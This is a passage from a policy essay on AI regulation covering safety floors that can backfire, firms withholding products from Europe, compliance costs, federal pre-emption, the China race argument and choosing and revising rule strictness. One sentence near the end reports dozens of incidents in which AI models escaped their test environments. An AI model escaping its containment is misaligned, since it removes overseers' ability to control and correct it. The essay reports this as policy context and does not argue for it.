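| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the paper's numerical case, the companies choose the revenue split that maximizes their joint profit. With a floor of 0.49 on the specialist, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue, contributes 0.245 and earns about 0.37, while the specialist only breaks even. Final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak floor on the specialist alone backfires under any split that gives both companies a share.

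The last row of the table shows why companies might welcome a rule that covers both. Without one, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half of the revenue from it, so both do less than would benefit them. Promises to each other to do more would not be believable, because if the developer contributed the promised 0.5, the specialist would earn most by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1. A legal minimum for both makes the promises believable, and each company's profit rises by a third.

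Both results depend heavily on customers paying for safety. If customers did not pay for it, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so no floor could make the product less safe. The victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly be people who never bought the product. The worry that a floor will backfire is therefore more realistic for faults that customers notice, such as bad medical advice, than for catastrophic risks.

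The model also assumes that the specialist can repair whatever the developer neglects. In practice, a company that makes hospital software can add filters and warnings, but it can't protect the developer's weights from theft. The model includes only one developer, so a specialist that receives a carelessly built AI system can't switch to a rival's. It also assumes that every firm follows the rules.

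Laufer and colleagues also solved nearly 50,000 games in which the companies invest in both safety and performance. The safety floor again backfired when it was set just below the level the companies would reach without regulation and applied mainly to the specialist. The inputs are invented, so the results can't show how common the problem is in practice. But they give a legislature that regulates hospitals' or employers' use of AI a reason to place some duties on the developers of the underlying models too.

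### Moving abroad, making two versions or leaving

Moving its head office abroad rarely exempts a company from an AI law, because most of these laws apply wherever the company supplies the model. The EU's obligations cover any general-purpose model that a provider puts on the European market, even one trained in California. Relocation is a bigger problem for rules on training or internal use, since a company could do the risky work elsewhere and sell the finished model at home. A legislature can prevent this by making access to its market depend on how the company developed the model.

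A company can also sell a different version in the strict country, or leave. Suppose that complying with European rules only in Europe costs a company €350 million a year: €150 million to meet the rules and €200 million to maintain a separate European version. Selling a single compliant version worldwide costs €400 million a year. If the company earns €1 billion a year in Europe before these costs, it makes two versions. If maintaining the separate version cost €300 million, it would follow the European standard everywhere. If it earned only €300 million in Europe, it would leave.

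The Brussels effect occurs when firms apply one jurisdiction's strict standard worldwide. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who analyse AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, cite Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after the EU required them. They doubt that the AI Act will have the same effect, because AI has become too entangled with geopolitical and industrial rivalry. They note that Google and Meta left China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

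Keeping a product out of a country protects it from some dangers more than others. Keeping out a chatbot that misuses personal data protects Europeans. A European ban on selling a model that can help someone build a biological weapon achieves much less. Europe would lose the model's benefits but still bear much of the risk, because an attacker could use the model elsewhere and a pandemic would spread to Europe.

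### AI products that reached Europe late or not at all

The best count of withheld models is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7%. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU.

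GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, usually data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. But it judged the causes from public sources, and companies may blame the law rather than admit a product was not ready. The data also end before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so they offer little evidence of how developers will respond to fines.

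Some of the delays mattered less than the totals suggest. The EU had to wait only once for the model that led Epoch AI's capability ranking, when the web version of Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late, and software developers in Europe could use the model from the first day. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not withhold or delay any of their public releases in the EU or UK.

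Products built on the models have been less available in the EU than the models themselves. In October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) listed Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as assistants that had launched in the United States but were largely unavailable in the EU.

Apple blames the delay of its European Union rollout on the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals equal access. The company complains that it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections (Associated Press, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). Apple says the Commission rejected its offer to introduce a solution over 18 months. The Commission replies that nothing in the law forbids new products and that Apple merely asked for an 18-month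 exemption, which would have denied other assistants an equal chance.

Some of the evidence supports Apple. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Europeans can use the new Siri on Macs, so the company is withholding it mainly where the dispute over access applies. British iPhone users have it too. But Heute's *Apple-KI* notes that Siri AI so far works without restrictions only in American English, so many Europeans would have had to wait anyway. A German blog post, mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, reports that Apple was calling the talks constructive by early November, and suggests that the company is using the EU as an excuse for an unfinished product.

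A threat to withhold one feature costs a company much less to carry out than a threat to leave the market. PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe* reports that Europe, including countries outside the EU, provides nearly 27% of Apple's sales. Apple can keep selling iPhones there without the new Siri. CEPA, a think tank, reports that many European policymakers believe companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. A regulator can test such claims by asking which duty prevents the launch, and whether the company has launched the same product in another country with a similar duty.

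Delays can still hurt other businesses. In a survey by ACT, an association of app companies, six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK reported delayed access to frontier models. This is compatible with GovAI's figure of 11% of releases arriving late. At that rate, a firm that wants to use eight releases has about a 61% chance that at least one is late, assuming the delays are independent. ACT also estimates average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm, but it is an industry group that campaigns on the issue.

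### Apps that disappeared after the data protection law

Small developers are more likely than large ones to leave altogether. Janssen, Kesler and co-authors (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

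Some of those exits may have been intended, since losing an app that cannot survive without misusing personal data does little harm. The fall in new apps is more worrying because nobody can tell in advance which ones will succeed. Using a model of the market, Janssen and co-authors estimated that the law reduced the total use of apps, and the benefit to users, by about a third in the long run. That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy. The law also applied to all apps with European users at once, so there was no unaffected group for a clean comparison.

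A similar exodus of frontier developers seems unlikely, because there are only a few and Europe is worth a lot to each of them. Small companies that adapt models are more like app developers, and a rule that imposes a fixed cost on them could drive many away without any of them appearing in GovAI's figures.

### Compliance costs and competition

The GDPR also provides some evidence for Sacks's objection that fixed costs favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising and other technology. Soon after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching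 most closely.

Experience probably adds to the advantage of large companies. GovAI suggests that delays became rarer partly because AI developers built up their compliance departments. Once a company has paid for lawyers and testing procedures, it can use them for every later model, whereas a new rival still has to pay for its own.

The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies. Several American proposals, including a Utah bill that died after the White House called it "unfixable", copy the state laws' limit of $500 million in revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). An exemption addresses most of the competition objection because it spares the companies that would struggle to pay for compliance, but it does not make their models any safer.

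A levy can lower the cost for small companies without exempting them from testing. Suppose three developers each have revenue of $20 billion, three others each have $200 million, and each of the six has one model that costs $10 million to test. If each pays for its own test, the small companies spend 5% of their revenue and the large ones 0.05%. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of all six would raise $60.6 million, enough for all the tests. Each small company would pay $200,000. Each large one would pay $20 million, and the large companies would object.

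Even with a levy, delay can still hurt a start-up that is running out of money more than a company with other products to sell. A regulator can help by reviewing small companies' models first, or by promising them an answer sooner when early tests find nothing alarming.

### Why countries comply with treaties

International agreements could reduce the advantage of moving to a country with weak rules. Governments generally do what their treaties require, and by the early 1990s several scholars had concluded that treaties need little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording or a lack of administrative capacity, and recommended help and negotiation rather than punishment.

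Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, gave a less cheerful explanation. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they often choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call a treaty deep if it moves countries far from what they would have done without it. Deep treaties can bring much larger benefits, but they need stronger enforcement because countries usually gain more by breaking them.

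Suppose two countries agree that their AI developers will publish safety frameworks, and that a country saves its developers $5 million by ignoring the agreement. A trade sanction that costs the country $1 billion is more than enough to deter it from cheating. If the countries instead agree to hold back each new model for 90 days, a country that cheats might gain a lead worth $10 billion, and the same sanction would not deter it. Perfect compliance with the first agreement would therefore be no evidence that the second could work.

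High compliance does not prove that a treaty is shallow, since strong enforcement would produce it too. A shallow treaty can also be a useful start if, for example, it creates inspections that a deeper one will need later. To judge a treaty's depth, one has to estimate what the countries would have done without it.

The same test applies to domestic AI laws. Many developers published safety frameworks before California required them. If every large developer now publishes one, the compliance rate will be 100%, but much of the protection would have existed without the law. A more useful measure would be how many developers run tests, fix problems or postpone releases because of the law.

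### Federal pre-emption of state laws

American states face a version of the same problem, because companies operate in all of them under different rules. A federal law can override state laws (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge such laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard.

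The best argument for pre-emption is that fifty sets of state rules can cost a great deal without adding much protection. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, made this case on 1 December, pointing to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so. In Schruers's view, inconsistent rules hurt small businesses most, and some services may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines, so a national authority seems the natural one to deal with them.

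Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that federal pre-emption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are nearly the same and cover only companies that can afford lawyers. The cost argument is much stronger for laws that affect ordinary businesses' use of AI.

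Opponents of pre-emption reply that Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law, so pre-emption could replace state rules with weaker ones or none. States can also try different approaches and correct them quickly. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center writes in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws.

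Companies and federal officials can also weaken a state's rules without an act of Congress. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based on notices. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

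The March framework would leave states some power over the use of AI. But *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the framework would bar them from regulating AI development or penalising developers for third parties' unlawful use of their products. If Congress adopted these limits without strong duties for developers, states could regulate only the companies that adapt and use AI, which is the arrangement most likely to backfire in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

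A compromise called floor pre-emption would set a national minimum and let states go further. Representative Lori Trahan proposed it on 19 November for the FRONTIER Act, whose original text would have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A floor would prevent the federal standard from weakening the strongest state laws, but companies might still face several sets of rules. Courts would also have to decide which laws are more protective. A law requiring an incident report within 72 hours is stricter about speed than one allowing 15 days, but the second might require a much more thorough report.

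Floor pre-emption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal standard, looks like the better choice while that standard is new and untested. The case for overriding all state laws would become stronger if the federal standard turned out to require inspections and tests that developers would not have accepted voluntarily. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and think states may move faster than Congress.

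### The claim that strict rules would hand China the lead

Supporters of pre-emption often add that state rules endanger America's lead over China, as David Sacks argued in March. The argument applies equally to strict federal rules, and the lead is in fact small. Asym Intel's *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026) quotes ratings from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, based on which chatbot's answers people prefer. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 58% of the time.

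If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones could catch up and win customers around the world, which might also make AI less safe. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, observes that Chinese laboratories release near-frontier models that anyone can download, with weaker safeguards. Restraint by companies that keep their models closed lasts only until an open model matches theirs. On this view, a strict American rule would make American models somewhat safer but drive users towards models that American regulators cannot control.

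The strongest reply is that most existing rules do not slow American developers much. Writing a framework and reporting incidents takes a few lawyers and engineers, but not a large share of a company's computing power. American rules can also apply to Chinese companies that sell in the United States, so they need not put American ones at a disadvantage at home. China has regulations too, and Apple has also withheld the new Siri there while it "works through regulatory requirements", according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*.

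Some safety rules may protect America's lead over China. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, years of faster research would be worth much less, so requiring firms to secure the weights serves both safety and competition. Export controls on AI chips also affect the race more directly than a reporting duty does, and Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in Congress to tighten them.

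The effect of stricter rules on the race depends on whether they delay releases or slow development. Suppose American developers are 180 days ahead. If each new model has to wait 60 days for testing while its developer works on the next one, the lead in released products falls to 120 days and stays there. If a rule instead slows development by 10%, the developers lose about 36 days of progress a year, and the lead disappears in about five years. Amodei's proposed wait before a much stronger model can help build its successor is closer to a rule that slows development. A release delay can also slow development somewhat by reducing the revenue that pays for research.

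The China argument is therefore weak against disclosure and security duties, moderately strong against long delays before release, and strongest against limits on development that China does not match. An agreement with China could weaken the argument further, but a limit on development would be a deep commitment in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, so each country would need a reliable way to detect cheating and a punishment large enough to outweigh the gain from it.

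Even a perfect American rule for American developers would not apply to the Chinese models that anyone can download. Congress could require American cloud companies that offer those models to test them, which would cover much of the models' commercial use. It could do little about people who run downloaded copies on their own computers.

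## Comparing possible levels of strictness and revising the choice

Foreign models that anyone can download, developers just below a threshold and firms that fake their tests all weaken a rule by leaving some risky activity unchanged. A legislature can therefore combine them in one estimate, the rule's reach, which is the share of risky activity that is both covered by the rule and carried out by developers who obey it. The protection gained is the reach multiplied by the reduction in harm where developers follow the rule.

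### Three packages

Suppose a legislature is choosing between three packages of rules (all figures are invented). The disclosure package, much like the American state laws, cuts expected harm by 20% where developers follow it. The advice package adds tests by outsiders, who can recommend changes but can't stop a release, and cuts harm by 50%. The veto package lets a regulator block a release after a bad test result, and cuts harm by 70%.

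More developers escape the rules as the packages get stricter, so disclosure reaches 95% of the risk, advice 85% and the veto 55%. Disclosure then cuts harm by 19%, advice by 42.5% and the veto by 38.5%. The veto cuts harm more than advice does if it reaches more than about 61% of the risk, and at 75% it would cut harm by 52.5%. Two people can therefore agree on how well each package works where developers follow it and still choose differently, because one expects the veto to reach 55% of the risk and the other 75%.

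The packages also differ in cost. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, disclosure costs $1 million per release, and outside tests cost $10 million per release. The veto package includes the tests and also delays each release by 30 days, at the $10 million a day used earlier, so it costs $310 million per release. Developers incur these costs only for releases that follow the rule.

| Package | Reach | Harm removed | Net benefit if yearly harm would be $20 billion | Net benefit if yearly harm would be $60 billion |
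|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 95% | 19% | $3.8 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Advice | 85% | 42.5% | $8.3 billion | $25.3 billion |
| Veto | 55% | 38.5% | $4.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Veto, better enforced | 75% | 52.5% | $5.9 billion | $26.9 billion |

With a reach of 55%, the veto is worse than advice however large the harm is, because the veto removes less harm and costs more. With a reach of 75%, the veto is better only if the expected harm without a rule exceeds about $45 billion a year, equivalent to a 4.5% yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The table leaves out the cost of the extra inspectors, which would raise the $45 billion threshold slightly.

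These results also assume that the firms that escape are no more dangerous than the rest. Suppose instead that four of the 20 releases carry half of the expected harm and come from reckless developers, who are the first to escape. As before, 17 releases (85%) follow the advice package and 15 (75%) follow the better-enforced veto. But three of the four reckless releases now escape the advice package, and all four escape the veto, along with one ordinary release.

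Protection falls to about 31% under advice and 33% under the veto. The veto's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to less than 2, and advice has the larger net benefit even if yearly harm would be $60 billion. But there is also reason to aim enforcement at the reckless developers, because bringing one of their releases back under the veto would remove almost 9% of all expected harm, compared with about 2% for an ordinary release.

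### Which estimate to improve first

A legislature will not know any of these inputs accurately, and some are not worth much effort to estimate. In the example with $60 billion of yearly harm, advice would still be better than disclosure even if disclosure worked twice as well as expected, so studying the effect of disclosure more closely would not change the decision.

The veto's reach is worth studying. If the reach is equally likely to be 55% or 75%, the veto's average net benefit is $23.3 billion, and the legislature should choose advice. If the legislature learned the true figure before choosing, it would switch to the veto half the time, and the average result would improve by about $760 million a year. The size of the harm matters at least as much, but a few months of research can improve an estimate of firms' behaviour far more than an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

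A regulator could run a rehearsal to estimate the veto's reach. It would ask each large developer to submit its next model under the proposed procedure, without any power to block the release, and record what each developer handed over and how late. Developers would probably cooperate more in a rehearsal than when a valuable release was at stake, so the result would be an upper limit on the veto's reach.

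The 70% is also uncertain, partly because it depends on what developers do with the extra time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to keep development no more than 12 months behind its normal pace so that a rival cannot catch up. Safety research has to halve the danger almost six times, because the final AI model would otherwise be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows.

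If a developer uses all its computing power, each halving takes about 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months. Development normally takes 18 months and may therefore last at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep both promises. Under one policy in the same scenario, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then develops at the normal pace, so every milestone is late by the length of that first stage. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

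The inputs come from one forecasting group's judgments, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. A regulator can start more simply by recording what developers found and fixed in each week of past delays. If they fixed almost nothing after the third week, a delay of more than three weeks would achieve little.

### Irreversible harm and the cost of waiting

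The main argument for starting with strict rules is that a mistake is worse when nobody can undo it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some of the industries that use the technology cannot switch back.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, to about 8% after 20 years. The best plan is to let the least dangerous industries use the technology first and reach full adoption only after about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

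They also find that it helps to ban the technology only in the industries where it could do the most harm, until the risk is low enough. For AI, this suggests a strict rule for a few of the worst dangers and a lighter one for everything else.

The 40 years should not be taken literally, because the inputs are illustrative and the model assumes that people learn about the danger by waiting, however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms come to light only when people use a product. In that case, a delay forgoes the benefits without revealing those harms.

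Suppose, in an example based on Gans's model, that an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years but has a 35% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3 a year. Using it for one year loses 0.05 on average, so a cautious regulator might refuse it. But if a year of full use reveals whether the system is harmful, and the regulator can then withdraw it if it is, the second year is worth 0.65 on average, for a total average gain of 0.6.

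If nobody can withdraw the system, full use from the start loses 0.1 over the two years, while a limited release to 46% of users gains about 0.1. The limited release has a 46% chance of revealing the harm, if there is any, before the remaining users adopt the system.

Both arguments can be right about different dangers. Developers can correct bad medical advice once it appears in use, so a regulator may learn more from a light rule with good incident reporting than from a long delay. A model that can help someone start a pandemic may not cause smaller harms first, and testers can look for that ability before the model is released. Gans also writes mainly about harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, not catastrophes.

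In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) treats delay as much more harmful. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far more capable than humans might cure ageing. If it raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen the average life even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. The calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived.

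Bostrom's argument is weak against a short review, even on generous assumptions about what AI could do. Suppose a 60-day review postponed the end of all human deaths by 60 days. About 10 million people, or roughly 0.12% of the world's population, would die because of the delay. Counting only lives, the review would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.12 percentage points. The argument is stronger against a pause of several decades.

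Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both by waiting and by using a technology. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast a firm may scale up and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. The firm faces no penalty below the cap, so it can still slow down if it discovers a problem that the regulator cannot see. However, the proof assumes a penalty so large that no firm exceeds the cap. A real regulator would have to find out how fast each firm is scaling up and prove it.

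Starting with a strict rule therefore makes most sense for irreversible harm that testers can look for before release, provided the rule constrains the developers most likely to cause it. Otherwise, a company that ignores the rule may cause the harm anyway.

### Starting light and building enforcement

The EU gave its AI Office strong powers before the office had many people to use them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. If each evaluation takes one person-year, as in the earlier estimate, they could just about evaluate the 32 new models forecast for 2026 if they did nothing else.

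The technical standards supporting the AI Act were also late. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard for high-risk AI only in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Companies that had prepared for the original date had spent money earlier than necessary, and they may wait longer next time.

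Starting with a lighter rule can give more protection when an authority isn't ready to enforce a stricter one. Suppose the veto in the example would reach only 55% of the risk for two years, while the regulator hires and trains its inspectors, and 75% after that. An immediate veto would remove 38.5% of the harm in each of the first two years. Starting with advice would remove 42.5%, or 4 points more each year, and would lose nothing afterwards if the legislature switched to the veto in the third year.

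The switch to stricter rules might never happen. If its probability is only 50%, the expected protection from the third year on is 47.5% instead of 52.5%, and the early gain is lost before the end of the fourth year. A legislature that wants to start with lighter rules should therefore write the later, stricter stage into the original law.

### Ways to revise a rule

California's experience suggests that a light law can lead to a stricter one. Its legislature dropped independent audits from SB 53, but in February 2026 state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, predicted that they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The law had been in effect for about a month, so California had not yet learned much from it.

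Governor Newsom moved sooner, publishing recommendations on 18 November 2026 that would replace companies' own standards with a state baseline, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Companies would need independent tests during training, development and deployment, and the state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom had recently signed bills that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors, so the state is starting to build some of the capacity the stricter rules would need.

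But these proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments. A legislature that waits for public alarm will tighten its rules late, and perhaps in a hurry. A review date in the law avoids this, especially if the law also specifies which data the reviewers must have and what happens to the rule if lawmakers don't act. That default favors the rule's opponents if the rule expires without renewal, since they only have to block a vote, and its supporters if the rule continues.

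Compute thresholds need changing more often than most duties, so it makes sense to let a regulator update them. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act tells the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, but this has not guaranteed quick action. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission had still not committed to a change two months later, Bertuzzi reported. A legislature could instead require the regulator to decide each year whether to keep or change the threshold, and to publish its reasons.

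A duty can also tighten automatically when an event named in the rule occurs. For example, the advice package could become the veto package once an outside tester finds that any model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. Developers would know years ahead that the stricter duty might come, which may improve compliance, as advance notice seems to have done for minimum wages. A count of reported incidents would be a poor trigger, because each developer could delay the stricter duty by reporting fewer of them. The number of trained inspectors is harder for developers to influence, but opponents could keep it low by cutting the agency's budget, so that trigger also needs a date by which the duty tightens regardless.

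Each change to a rule also invites lobbying. The EU amended its AI Act to deal with problems such as the missing standards, but it changed the Act's scope as well as its dates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the amendment largely moved AI in machinery out of the Act and into the machinery rules, and narrowed what counts as a safety component. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which further duties to limit for some products that other EU laws already cover. Removing duplicate duties may well be sensible, but the pending decision gives companies another reason to lobby.

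Suppose, for illustration, that each review has a 20% chance of letting companies weaken the rule by a fifth. The expected loss is 4% per review. If five yearly reviews brought no improvements, they would leave the rule with about 82% of its original protection on average, while a single review would leave it with 96%. Yearly reviews are therefore worthwhile only if each improves the rule by more than about 4%. As a compromise, the regulator could update the numbers every year based on published evidence and reopen the duties less often.

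### Waiting until AI makes compliance cheap

Some duties might become much cheaper to meet if legislators waited. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI systems will soon do much of the work that AI rules require. They could test other models, watch for security incidents, write reports and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, but they agree that falling compliance costs would make the choice less painful.

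They propose "automatability triggers", under which a duty takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. In their sample clause, the law would take effect one month after the commerce secretary finds an automated system that can identify the models the law covers. The system must wrongly include no more than 1% of models and miss no more than 1%. It must also be available to every firm on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.

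Cheaper compliance would also lead more developers to follow a rule. In the simple model of compliance, a developer that expects a penalty of $5 million will skip a $10 million test, but it will run one that costs $10,000. Small developers would benefit most, so legislators would have less reason to exempt them.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap, in which case the law would start too late. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to measure how much a tool saves, and harder to predict what it will save each firm. They add that AI can't shorten a waiting period that the law sets in days, or replace people where a test needs human judgment.

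In the three-package example, completely automating the outside tests would save almost the whole cost of the advice package but only about 3% of the veto package's $310 million per release, because $300 million of that is the cost of the 30-day wait. An automatability trigger therefore suits reports and routine tests much better than a veto.

The trigger could also discourage AI companies from finishing compliance tools, which they are well placed to build, because finishing one would bring the duty into force. A legislature can limit this delay by starting the duty when the tool is ready or on a fixed date, whichever comes first, and by starting it at once if testers find a dangerous capability. Someone independent also has to check the 1% error rates on models that were not used to develop the tool, since a cheap test is no use if it is inaccurate.

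### What to change when a rule is not working

When a rule gives less protection than expected, a regulator needs to find out why before it changes anything. Higher fines do little to stop firms from avoiding a rule legally, and a lower standard rewards firms that only pretended they could not meet the old one. The signs in the table can have other causes, so a regulator should check a few firms' records before acting on any of the signs.

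| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms make no attempt to meet the standard, although fines are regular | Compliance costs more than the expected penalty | Enforcement: raise the penalty and make it grow with the breach. If that is impossible, lower the standard |
| Declared compute clusters just below the threshold, and data-centre records confirm it | Avoidance | Scope: phase in the duties and count related training together |
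| Declared compute clusters just below the threshold, but the records show more | Evasion | Enforcement: check records routinely and punish false figures |
| Testers find dangerous abilities in models below the threshold | Better training methods, or heavy computation during use | Scope: designate those models, then consider a lower threshold |
| Most models under heavy duties turn out to be harmless | The threshold has become too low for those duties | Scope: raise it for heavy duties and keep light ones below |
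| Test results improve, but failures in ordinary use do not | Firms are gaming the tests | Enforcement: repeat the tests with another tester. Standard: replace tests that firms have learned to pass |
| Reported incidents fall, but inspectors find as many as before | Underreporting | Enforcement: punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself |
| Developers rewrite their safety frameworks to promise less | The law lets them set their own standard | Standard: put a minimum in the law |
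| Reviews pile up, or finish only just before the deadline | Too few testers, or incomplete files from developers | Enforcement: hire testers and start the clock only when the file is complete |
| A product is missing in one country but on sale in others with similar duties | The company is bargaining, or has another reason for the delay | Nothing, until the company shows which duty prevents the launch |
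| Every firm complies, and none has changed or postponed a release | The standard asks only for what firms already did | Standard: raise it, if the remaining danger justifies the cost |
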